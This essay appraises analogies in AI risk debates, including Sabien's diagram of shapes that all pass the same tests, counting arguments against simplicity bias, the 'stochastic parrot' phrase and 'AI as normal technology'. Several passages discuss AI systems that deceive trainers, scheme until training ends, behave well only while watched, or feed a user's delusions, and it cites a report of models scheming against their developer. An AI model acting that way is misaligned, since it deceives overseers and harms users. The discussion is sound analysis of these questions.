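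The co-worker analogy correctly illustrates that one can't establish a sinister motive by counting the motives that fit, but it is weak evidence that AI systems are friendly. People trust the cookies because they know a great deal about human beings and because very few colleagues poison anyone. They have no comparable knowledge of new kinds of AI. The supplement also says that chatbots are trained "over and over" until the right behaviour appears, and nobody has trained the co-worker that way. A poisoner is a poor match for the book's worry, which is about odd drives rather than malice. A closer match would be someone who bakes to be popular and might stop being kind if something else worked better. As some specific evidence, the supplement reports that ChatGPT can explain that feeding a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, but sometimes feeds them anyway.

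The second comparison is with people who use genetic engineering to make their descendants smarter over many generations. The descendants could eventually defeat everybody else easily, but they would pass through intermediate stages, so society would have more than "one try" at making the process safe. These people don't exist either, so if nonexistence ruins the dragon example, it ruins this one too. It is better to treat both as illustrations and ask what each assumes. The dragon example assumes that nobody can change the dragons' motives along the way. The example of enhanced humans depends on people noticing problems early enough to fix them, and on the fixes lasting. S.K. thinks the enhanced humans would be easier to align because they would keep most human instincts.

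Barnett and colleagues use a real example, Microsoft, which they describe as difficult to shut off but unable to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe and correct them. As a claim about what is possible, the analogy works, since one company is enough to show that the middle range exists. It doesn't show how long an AI would stay in that range, or whether its behaviour during that time would reveal what it would do later. Microsoft is also made up of people who can quit, leak documents or testify against it. Bostrom's 2003 paper had already excluded corporations from its definition of superintelligence because they aren't integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

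The argument depends most on the last comparison. Barnett and colleagues argue that training resembles a person's learning more closely than it resembles evolution, because training and learning both act directly on the network that produces behaviour. They observe that a person raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably consider it immoral too, and conclude, "You do get what you train for." They are using the comparison as evidence, so disanalogies matter. S.K. objects that people have always had extramarital affairs in societies that condemn them. The essay claims that upbringing predicts both behaviour and moral opinions, and the objection counts only against the claim about behaviour.

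A child also has a human brain, which may be especially good at absorbing the rules of the people around it. The keepers of Cotra's chimpanzees also gave them a human upbringing. A critic could put Barnett's question about the golden retriever to him and his co-authors, and ask why they picked the child. A fair test would compare many attempts to teach different things to different kinds of learner, including failed attempts.

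### Does the argument have to be empirical?

The most direct reply to the essay is that it requires the wrong kind of support. One commenter on the forum copy wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, since the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter reasoned that if they could think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers that current models can't carry out, that was reason enough to worry that later models would manage it. They also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss the setting as artificial, although the experiment was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible.

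The book's argument relies on premises about what training does to neural networks. Logic alone can't establish those premises, even though an argument can be valid without any data. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that disaster is nearly certain, but the imagined strategy for deceiving trainers shows only that deception is possible.

Others accepted part of the charge. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that "this does not mean they're wrong". Its author puts the risk at about 10%. Transformer's *Book Review*, which shares many of the book's worries, found the parables "often effective" but thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had used far too little of the growing evidence that their concerns are materializing. A reader replied that the online supplement covers much more of it.

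A critic can also accept the book's premise about motives but reject its conclusion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that alien motives would be a problem in a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. But he thinks developers should aim instead for systems that follow instructions safely, and that such systems could have quite imperfect motives without causing a catastrophe. If he is right, the book's argument fails even if all its parables are apt.

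## The diagram of shapes that all pass the same test

*Deadly by Default* is an essay by Duncan Sabien, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but was giving his own views. He wanted to set out the whole case for worrying about AI in language a smart high-school student could follow. Where he explains why developers can't simply install the goals they want, a step of the argument depends on a drawing. This makes the drawing harder to skip than the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because a reader who skips those can still find the argument elsewhere.

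### What the drawing shows

The teal lines stand for the tests a system must pass in training, and a black shape that fits them stands for the system its developers hoped to grow. Sabien then shows other black shapes that fit the lines about equally well but differ greatly from the intended one. He explains that the tests are the only constraint and everything else "can mutate freely". He imagines a reader who wants to close the gaps between the lines, and answers that the shape could then grow out of the page into a third dimension, or shatter inwards.

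If even one odd shape fits the lines, then passing the tests doesn't prove that developers have the system they wanted. That conclusion is correct, but it is only about what is possible. Readers may also take the drawing to mean that developers will probably get one of the odd shapes. Sabien makes this bolder claim himself when he writes that most of the structures that behave properly in training don't resemble what the programmers had in mind, and that any particular goal is "a very small target in a very large space". He is making a counting argument, comparing the number of ways to go wrong with the number of ways to go right and treating the result as a guide to what will happen.

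Sabien applies the claim beyond teenagers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he described Yudkowsky as thinking it easier "by many orders of magnitude" to create a very capable system that doesn't care about human flourishing than one that does.

### A line and a wiggly curve

Counting possibilities is a good guide only if they are about equally likely. Curve fitting makes this problem easy to see, and Zack M. Davis, a programmer who became the drawing's main critic, describes deep learning as a curve-fitting technique in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*.

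Suppose the training data are four points, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The straight line y = x goes through all of them. So does

y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any value of c, because the added term is zero at each of the four points. The curves disagree wildly elsewhere. At x = 4 the line gives 4, the curve with c = 1 gives 28, and the curve with c = −1 gives −20. The line is one of infinitely many curves that pass the test, so someone who merely counted curves would give it almost no chance. By the same reasoning nobody could ever predict a fifth point. A method that prefers simple curves will choose the line, and if the process that produced the data is also simple, it will often be right.

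Neural networks have a preference of this kind. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, write that networks tend to fit their data with relatively simple functions, and that researchers widely regard this as key to their success. (A function here is the whole rule that takes a network from inputs to outputs.)

One explanation is that many settings of a network's internal numbers compute the same function. A simple function needs fewer of those numbers, or tolerates errors in some of them, so the rest can vary without changing the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 settings compute one simple function that passes the tests, and that 99 complicated functions also pass but have only one setting each. The simple function is only 1 of the 100 functions that pass, but if training picks at random among the passing settings, it produces the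 simple function about 91% of the time (1,000 in 1,099). Gradient descent doesn't pick at random, but it finds large regions of good settings more easily than small ones. Singular learning theory, which AXRP's episode 31 (2024) describes as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep networks, is one attempt to make this reasoning exact.

The strength of this preference depends partly on how engineers build the network. Teney and colleagues build on evidence that the preference comes from a common component called a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. They got better results on several kinds of task, including some that use tables of data, by replacing this component with ones that favour more complex functions.

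### The argument on LessWrong

The drawing came up in a LessWrong discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone asked why Christiano's comparison with selective breeding didn't undermine the book. Sabien answered with tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Natural selection shaped how tigers look to their prey but didn't constrain how they look to humans. Sabien expected AI systems to surprise researchers similarly, in ways nobody had thought to check, and quoted the passage about the shapes.

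He also raised an objection that he said he hadn't had time for in the essay, which is that training would most likely produce the simple, boring shape. He answered that the shape might look simple on the page and be strange in the third dimension. This doesn't really meet the objection, because a preference for simplicity would apply in the third dimension too. A better answer is that a simple solution can still be one an onlooker wouldn't have guessed, like the tiger's orange fur. Mammals have no green pigment for their fur, so orange was a fairly simple way to fool a deer.

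Davis thought the question of simplicity was far too important to be an afterthought. If training roughly finds the simplest function that fits the data, then the existence of a huge number of others explains very little, and someone who expects misalignment has to show that the *simplest* function is misaligned. He came to the subject as a long-time LessWrong reader, and says elsewhere that the picture of deep learning he got from the site felt markedly different from the one in standard textbooks.

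In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares had quoted the actor Stephen Fry's praise for the authors' "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable". Davis also feared that people who write for outsiders get better at allegories and run out of time for the explanation that would convince an expert.

Sabien replied that the only sensible starting assumption is that developers don't know how to choose the right data. He thought that, as in computer security, people who say a system is safe should have to show that they have covered every weakness. Davis didn't dispute the danger, and had given copies of the book to two mathematics professors and $1,000 to the institute. But he said that writing the essay for middle schoolers didn't justify the drawing. If the problem is that nobody knows which data would produce good behaviour, he argued, the essay should say that people don't know what teal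 shape to draw, rather than suggest that the black shape could be almost anything.

Sabien granted that the preference for simple functions is real and gives some cause for hope, but he thought Davis was making too much of it. A bias *towards* simplicity seemed too weak to make the problem go away. He denied that his essay contained falsehoods excused by their usefulness to children. He said he had believed what he wrote and still did, with slightly less confidence, and that he would label any helpful falsehood. He added that even a perfect teal shape wouldn't be enough on its own, and promised to separate the two problems more clearly in future writing.

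Davis answered that the drawing still treated a shape's complexity as irrelevant. He thought middle schoolers could understand simplicity, and suggested a picture of a box partly hidden behind a tree. Most people who see such a picture assume there is one box, not two that happen to line up.

### A simple function can still be harmful

Joe Rogero, who works on the institute's communications team, then sided with Sabien. He didn't see why a preference for simple functions would lead to safe ones. The papers Davis had cited might show that AI systems will be efficient, he wrote, but not that they will be nice. A result that looks weird to people might be simple in a way they haven't noticed.

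This is a good reply to anyone who thinks simplicity makes AI safe. In the invented example, training produces the simple function 91% of the time whether that function is helpful or lethal. But Davis hadn't claimed that. He thought today's language models seem fairly safe because people can look at the text the models learn to imitate. He expected this to stop being reassuring once AI systems train other AI systems on generated data too quickly for people to check. Rogero pointed out that most companies seem to plan to do this.

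By now they agreed that developers choose the data, that training favours simple functions that fit the data, that the data probably don't fully specify what the developers want, and that the result is probably something else. Rogero therefore couldn't see what was wrong with the drawing. Davis answered with a syllogism: all squares are quadrilaterals, all rectangles are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles. All three statements are true, but the third doesn't follow from the first two.

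Davis also gave an example of a failure that the drawing explains badly. Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it, even when a person would see no reason to. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that this often happens because the classifier uses patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to humans. The designers didn't want this, but it came from regularities in their data rather than an arbitrary choice among countless shapes. Rogero suggested redrawing the picture so that the black shape conforms to every regularity in the data, including those that people can't see, and looks weird for that reason.

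The redrawn picture is better, but it doesn't show how predictable the weirdness is. Davis thought that the institute assumes in much of its writing, including the book's fourth chapter, that training is chaotic, so two attempts could produce quite different preferences. He cited evidence that training is more regular. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found continuous paths of good settings connecting the results of separate training runs, and Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data can learn such similar internal representations that one model can use another's without further training. Neither result is about the goals of a superintelligence, but both count against a picture in which everything that fits the tests is equally likely.

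He also asked how constitutional AI, in which a language model rates another model's answers against written principles, could work at all if the results of training were unpredictable. Davis accepted that the danger grows as companies rely more on rewards and less on human text, because a mistaken reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. This affects which techniques a treaty should restrict.

Rogero still thought the conclusion followed if developers can't choose data that constrain the system well enough, and he offered to arrange a conversation. Davis still thought the drawing gave a bad reason for a conclusion that might be true. When asked, he said he would of course think disaster more likely if he were convinced that the simplest functions are nowhere near human values, and he asked to see the paper.

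### An illustration that changes the argument

Sabien could have told Davis that the shapes were only an illustration. He had introduced the drawing with the word "metaphorically", and his postscript calls each of the essay's ten points a "sazen", his term for an accurate summary that can't by itself convey the full idea to a newcomer. The postscript also tells readers not to assume that a claim is false because they find a flaw in his brief account of it. Instead he defended what the shapes imply, so their role didn't shift. When he mentioned that the essay's version was for middle schoolers, he was offering a three-dimensional one to strengthen it.

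He said that developers should have to prove their systems safe. This lowers what the drawing needs to show, because an unexplained gap in the tests is then enough for concern. But he wasn't falling back on the claim that danger is merely possible, since the essay already says that people should take plausible risks very seriously until they can rule them out.

The drawing is still an illustration, in the sense that nobody's belief depends on the shapes being real. The security officer's lily pond was also imaginary, but it kept the fact that mattered, the doubling. Sabien's drawing leaves out how likely training is to produce each shape, and the bolder conclusion depends on that likelihood. A reader can therefore understand the drawing perfectly and learn a faulty inference from it. The postscript is right that a flawed summary doesn't refute a claim, but someone who has only the summary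 still lacks a good reason to believe the claim.

Sabien doesn't warn readers about this in the essay. Just before the drawing, he compares AI systems to children who follow the rules only while adults are watching. He cautions that this metaphor can give false intuitions, such as that the systems must be conscious, but he gives no such caution about the shapes. Davis attacked the inference that the drawing invites, so his criticism isn't misdirected, and he repeatedly said that the danger could be real anyway.

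### What a better count would need

A counting argument can survive this criticism if it gives each possibility a weight. Let G be the total probability that training produces a system that passes the tests and has the intended goals, and B the probability that it produces one that passes with other goals. Then

chance of the wrong goals, given a pass = B / (G + B)

The drawing shows that many different shapes contribute to B, but not that B is large. Showing that requires an account of how training distributes the probability. Another commenter accepted that every count needs weights, and argued that most goals come out misaligned under any reasonable weighting. If true, this would be enough to show that B is large, but it still needs to be defended.

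Treating everything equally doesn't settle the weights, because they depend on what one treats equally. Commenters disputed this point under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 post. One side started from a computer that reads a program one bit at a time, with 0 and 1 equally likely at every step. A particular 10-bit program is then 1,024 times as likely as a particular 20-bit one, so giving 0 and 1 equal odds produces a strong preference for short programs. The other side denied that such a preference counts as indifference and doubted that reasoning about idealized computers applies to neural networks.

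Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offered the most promising repair. He argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. A system built to pursue whatever goal is stored in a slot may be simpler than one built to pursue helpfulness. If chance determines which goal fills the slot, the count matters again, because there are far more harmful goals than good ones. The tests wouldn't remove the harmful ones, because a capable schemer with almost any goal would give the right answers until training was over.

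This argument assumes a system that already understands its situation and can plan a long deception. Byrnes acknowledged that deception takes extra computation, which makes it less likely if training favours functions that are quick to run. He also agreed that without scheming, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom, and he wasn't sure that scheming was a good way to think about the best language models of the time. Davis admitted that he had assumed, without saying so, that training prefers quick functions, and that he needed to think more about deceptive functions.

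## The stochastic parrot

Sabien drew his shapes to explain a worry. Perhaps the best-known comparison from sceptics is only two words long, and people have drawn conclusions from it just as freely. The linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, called language models stochastic parrots in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper that asked whether anyone needed ever larger models. ("Stochastic" means random, with some outcomes more likely than others.)

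Someone who uses the phrase may be making any of three claims:

1. Developers train language models to predict text.
2. The models don't understand the text.
3. Because they don't understand it, they can't do a certain task or pose a certain danger.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about training, at least for the first stage of building a model. The claim about understanding is partly philosophical, while the claim about ability is a testable prediction. Each claim needs its own support, but people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for all three.

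### Form without meaning

The 2021 paper introduces the parrot after an account of how people read. Human speakers share common ground, intend to convey something and keep track of each other's thoughts. Bender and her co-authors think readers bring the same habits to a machine's text and supply the coherence they find there. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only forms, so the models "do not have access to meaning". They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning".

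This definition describes how a model is trained and whether it understands language, but not how capable it is. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" allows for high scores, since it asks what researchers would learn if a model could "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". It also doesn't treat a lack of understanding as reassuring. Many of the dangers it lists arise because people take fluent text for the words of someone accountable for it. In one case, a translation system turned a Palestinian man's Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

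Defenders of the phrase can fairly reply to critics of the parrot comparison that the argument about meaning doesn't depend on it. Bender and her colleague Koller had published that argument in 2020. Bender credits the argument to that paper in her slides for one talk, and in her slides for a medical lecture she puts form and meaning under one heading and the parrots under another. In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she said that real parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". She thought the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, was a better source for the metaphor than the animal.

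Her argument about language models would be just as good if biologists showed that parrots understand every word they say. So the parrot is an illustration, by the same test that applied to the security officer's lily pond, and a critic who replies that parrots are clever birds is making a misdirected refutation. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, in which Benjamin Riley defends the phrase as a metaphor, includes a footnote meant to preempt this reply.

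### "Just by chance"

Bender has also drawn conclusions about what models can do from her view that they don't understand language. On 12 November 2024 she gave a lecture at Harvey Mudd College called "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that they might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers every question with a random stock phrase. She doubted that giving a model reliable documents would help much, because "paper mache of good data is still paper mache".

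Bender is right that predicting the next word includes no separate step for checking whether a statement is true, but it doesn't follow that correct answers are luck. A clerk who copies an accurate railway timetable in a script he can't read will produce correct departure times, and he will do better if someone gives him a better timetable. In this he is unlike a Magic 8 Ball, whose replies have no connection with the question. Bender makes a stronger point when she says that people who read a model's answer have no idea where it came from, because that makes errors harder to catch.

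The interview three weeks earlier contains both the bold claim and the modest explanation. Bender said that she and her co-authors had wanted the phrase to "make vivid" how language models produce only the form of language. She complained that people had started using it as an insult, and said that for a language model "it's just a description". She also said that a model only works out a likely next word, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". She combined the two again in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, where she explained the phrase as a way to make a lack of understanding vivid and also said that the systems don't reason or create.

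The texts don't show a role shift here. "Just a description" was not a retreat to the claim about training, because Bender explained that the phrase means a model has no inner life, which is, if anything, a bolder claim than the 2021 definition. When one interviewer suggested that models produce new text, she answered, correctly, that "stochastic" already allows for this. When another passed on a professor's joke that he also thinks one word at a time, she returned to form and meaning. She withdrew nothing either time, and soon afterwards she publicly repeated the claim about chance. Her inference from understanding to ability is weak, but she made it openly.

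### Two co-authors, two explanations

Mitchell gave a more modest explanation in a March 2026 essay, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The LessWrong post *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* (2026) discusses the essay, and a commenter there quotes it. Mitchell writes that language models learn by "parroting", meaning that they follow a text piece by piece and are rewarded for predicting the next piece correctly. She says "stochastic parrot" does not refer to larger "AI systems", and that it was meant to name an error in logic, in which people hear fluent language, associate it with intelligence and conclude that the machine is intelligent.

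Bender had used the phrase more broadly. In the 2024 interview she called the AI overview at the top of Google's results "a stochastic parrot thing", although it is part of a search product and not a bare language model. So two of the four co-authors disagree about what counts as a stochastic parrot. Different people held the bolder and the more modest position, as Shackel said they might, and a reader who heard Bender's lecture and later read Mitchell's essay could easily mistake this for someone backing down.

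The LessWrong post expresses doubt that the phrase originally had the purpose Mitchell describes. But when it quotes the sentence that defines the phrase, it leaves out the opening words, "Contrary to how it may seem when we observe its output", which warn about appearances. Those words support Mitchell's reading, though the reading is incomplete because the rest of the sentence makes a claim about the machine itself.

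*Hunting undead stochastic parrots* also explicitly accuses critics of shifting. It separates seven claims that people have made with the phrase, including that models only repeat statistical patterns between words, lack the inner operations of reasoning, can't update what they know, and can't take responsibility for what they say. It describes the people who use the phrase as a "conflationary alliance", a group held together by an ambiguous term, and says that critics who lose on one version can "shift to another without acknowledging the move". It adds that this isn't necessarily intentional.

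Some of its evidence shows disagreement better than it shows shifting. It attributes to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, the view that reasoning requires explicit manipulation of symbols, and to Bender the view that models can't be answerable for claims. These are separate objections, so refuting Marcus would not require Bender to concede anything.

The post's claim that the 2021 definition describes a Markov chain is also wrong. A Markov chain here is a program that picks each word from a table of what usually followed the last few. A commenter objected that Bender and her co-authors knew the difference, and the paper supports this. In it, they contrast older models, which predicted a word from the preceding few, usually five or fewer, with newer ones, which use far longer stretches of text and can seem coherent over paragraphs. Showing that modern models aren't Markov chains therefore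 doesn't affect the paper's argument about meaning.

The same commenter thought that as models did things sceptics hadn't expected, the sceptics had moved towards versions of their argument that no evidence could refute. The commenter's favourite example was the claim in Bender and Koller's 2020 paper that completing the sentence "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". The argument about meaning was clearly being used to support a prediction about a task, a year before the parrot analogy appeared, and the prediction failed. But the later lecture doesn't fit the commenter's account of sceptics changing their argument, because in 2024 Bender was still saying that correct answers were luck.

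### From parrots to doom

Other people have linked the phrase to doubts about AI's danger. TIME's 2023 profile of Margaret Mitchell says she believes that AI is less powerful than many people claim and that talk of it ending the world helps the companies promoting it. The next sentence describes the 2021 paper as arguing that systems like ChatGPT are "little more than high-powered autocomplete tools". This placement strongly suggests that the paper's argument supports her view, though the profile doesn't say so.

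In November 2026, the journalist Gil Durán asked in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* whether the "apocalyptic storyline" was a marketing scheme. He introduced Gebru as co-author of the paper that "exposed what AI chatbots actually are". Gebru didn't mention parrots in her opening answer. She said that "magical machine gods don't exist", and talked about billionaires who present themselves as the only people fit to control AI, and about companies hoping to sell shares and win defence contracts. These motives might explain why some people talk about extinction, but they don't show whether those people are wrong. Durán used the paper as a credential for questioning the apocalyptic storyline, which is odd given how much of the paper is about harm.

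### Barak's objection

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (June 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak criticized the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a guide to language models' abilities. He called the metaphor "literally true" in one sense, because developers train the models to reproduce the probabilities of their training text. But he thought it misleading, since the training objective doesn't reveal what a model can do.

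His evidence was a comparison between two sizes of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Developers measure prediction error with a number called the loss, and raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives, roughly, the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token:

- 13 billion parameters: loss 1.97, so *e*^(−1.97) ≈ 14%
- 175 billion parameters: loss 1.73, so *e*^(−1.73) ≈ 17.7%

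The larger model was only slightly better at parroting text, but it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94.2% accuracy, against 9.2% for the smaller one. These figures also count against the Magic 8 Ball analogy. Such a subtraction has hundreds of possible answers, so a random guess would almost never be right, and a bigger ball would guess no better.

Barak's second example is AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict the moves of human Go players and then surpassed them by playing against itself. The human games later turned out to be unnecessary. This example is less convincing as a defence of text prediction, because a program that plays itself is learning to win, not to imitate. But it has become more relevant to language models since he wrote, because companies now follow the first stage of training with others that reward a model for correct solutions or for answers people prefer.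 A commenter on the LessWrong post thought that "solely" predicting text was a fair description of a model after the first stage but not after the later ones. So even the claim about training now needs a qualification.

Barak's "literally true" also concedes too much. It fits the part of the definition about probabilities, but not "without any reference to meaning", which no training objective establishes by itself. Subtraction scores don't refute that part either. Barak didn't say they did, and he noted that many of the paper's criticisms of large models don't rely on the metaphor. He objected to what the metaphor suggests about the models' ability, and his objection succeeds on that point.

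### What a proof can test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

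Nobody produces such a proof by luck, so the result counts heavily against the claim that models can't do hard intellectual work. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Guidance would not have helped a system that answered at random. The proof doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable about medicine or train times, where no program checks each step. Someone who distrusts it on those subjects may well be right, but needs to cite its error rate rather than its lack of understanding.

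The proof doesn't affect the claim about training, since it isn't evidence of how developers built the model. Whether it shows understanding is harder to settle. Lean accepts or rejects strings of symbols by fixed rules, and nobody supposes that it knows what a prime number is. A defender of the parrot analogy could therefore say that the model produced the proof by manipulating form without understanding its meaning. That position is consistent, but if form alone can settle the Riemann hypothesis, a lack of understanding is a poor reason to expect a model to fail.

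Whether any result could count as evidence of understanding depends on how understanding is defined. A footnote in the 2021 paper makes communicative intent depend on whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Mathematical skill is irrelevant to that test. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio takes a similar view in *🎯🦜* (2026), his line-by-line reading of the paper's definition of a stochastic parrot, writing that "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". But if understanding means having an internal picture of the subject that guides the answer, researchers can look for one. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* cites work suggesting that some models develop partly coherent pictures of this kind. Salvaggio has most trouble with the 2021 paper's claim that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the reader's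 state of mind, because companies use human feedback to fit their models' answers to an imagined reader.

Some defenders of the parrot analogy have stopped arguing about ability. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (2026), Ray and Guest ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost" rather than whether language models work. They criticise people who use the parrot only to deflate hype, and want to keep it for describing what people lose when they hand over mental work. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) granted that systems that write and run code were producing real improvements, and proposed calling these systems "stochastic flocks". In *on flocks*, he reports that Mitchell's essay made him hesitate about the new name, and that he had said he was "kind of done" with "stochastic parrot" because it "just makes everyone too weird about it".

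A model's proof about prime numbers doesn't show that a model would harm anyone, but it removes one reason to be confident that no model could, namely that parrots can't do anything difficult. The harms that Bender and her co-authors described in 2021 don't depend on whether models can do difficult things. A company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells the public, for example, doesn't increase because another model can do mathematics.

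## AI as a normal technology, like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think AI could become very capable and still take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. People who call a language model a parrot, by contrast, usually doubt what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor made their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely discussed essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

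"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" more broadly than most people do, applying it even to "transformative, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet". It rejects treating AI as "akin to a separate species" that might become superintelligent and shape its own future. The paper says it is "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and it doesn't answer objections point by point.

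### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The history of electricity helps much more with the prediction than with the other two.

Calling AI a normal technology means, roughly, that it is a tool people can control and that it is inaccurate to think of it as a humanlike intelligence. Evidence for this view has to come from AI systems and the people who use them, so facts about dynamos can't support it. Platformer's report that OpenAI models schemed against the company for months is some evidence against it.

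Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. They call this their median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. The prediction relies heavily on historical precedent.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends making society resilient, meaning able to absorb and recover from harm, and avoiding drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. It argues that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. That may be true, but someone who is unsure whether AI is normal also has to consider how bad it would be to skip the measures and be wrong.

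In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the barriers to using AI widely. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, which Narayanan and Kapoor think "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They add that it is coherent to accept one argument without the other. So the slow spread of electricity is no reason to think that a misaligned system would be easy to control, and they don't say it is.

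### Forty years of dynamos

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that the benefits of electric dynamos in factories did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained the delay in a 1990 paper, which History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* summarises. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

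A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one big engine, so owners had to arrange the building around that engine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else as it was, which gained them little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. These changes required new buildings, new jobs and a lot of trial and error.

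David was writing about computers, which in 1990 had also done little for productivity. American output per hour then grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The economist Paul Krugman says that studying electrification helped economists understand and predict this delayed payoff. People therefore used the electricity analogy to make a prediction before they knew the answer, and 1a3orn could not find a prediction like that for the evolution analogy.

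Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same idea to AI by dividing its progress into stages. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use it is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit, partly because the early stages need feedback from the later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years to develop because the company had to test them on real roads.

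Faster invention may not help much if testing remains slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery a hundred times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over eight years to reach patients, only about a third less than before.

### What the past cases can support

Steam, electricity and computing are a very small reference class for concluding that AI will be slow to bring gains, and they were slow for partly different reasons. The IMF's magazine (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought gains only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small fraction of the economy. Krugman thinks electrification is a good example but wants to give equal weight to two other episodes: the productivity boom after the Second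 World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the computer boom, which faded disappointingly early. A writer could use either episode to draw a different lesson.

The past cases are more useful as evidence of a shared mechanism. In Norton's terms, the covering fact would be that a new capability changes an economy only as fast as organisations change to use it. Narayanan seems to intend the comparison this way. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, present factory electrification as a "historical analogy" for organisational change. If the covering fact holds for AI, electricity is one well-documented example of it.

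Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for the mechanism in AI itself. Their 2025 guide distinguishes giving people access to AI from getting them to use it productively. Surveys by the American Medical Association found that 11% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023 and about 12% in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But they also report that this use increased dramatically with GPT-5, which switches models automatically. That weakens the example as support for their case, because a change to the product removed the barrier without any reorganisation of society.

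More recent evidence also fits a slow start. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI little or not at all, and that its effects on overall productivity seemed small so far. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but so would many people who think that AI will transform the economy suddenly once it passes some threshold, so the finding does little to favor either view.

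The factories also had to wait for things that AI users already have. *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, found that factories near hydropower plants were more likely to electrify, and linked delays to electricity transmission and finance. Most factories may also have waited because electric power was too expensive at first. AI reaches its users over an internet that already exists, often free of charge. If 15 of the 40 years were spent waiting for power lines and loans, only the other 25 are relevant to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the difference. They think instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels dramatically faster because people must keep deciding whether to use each new feature.

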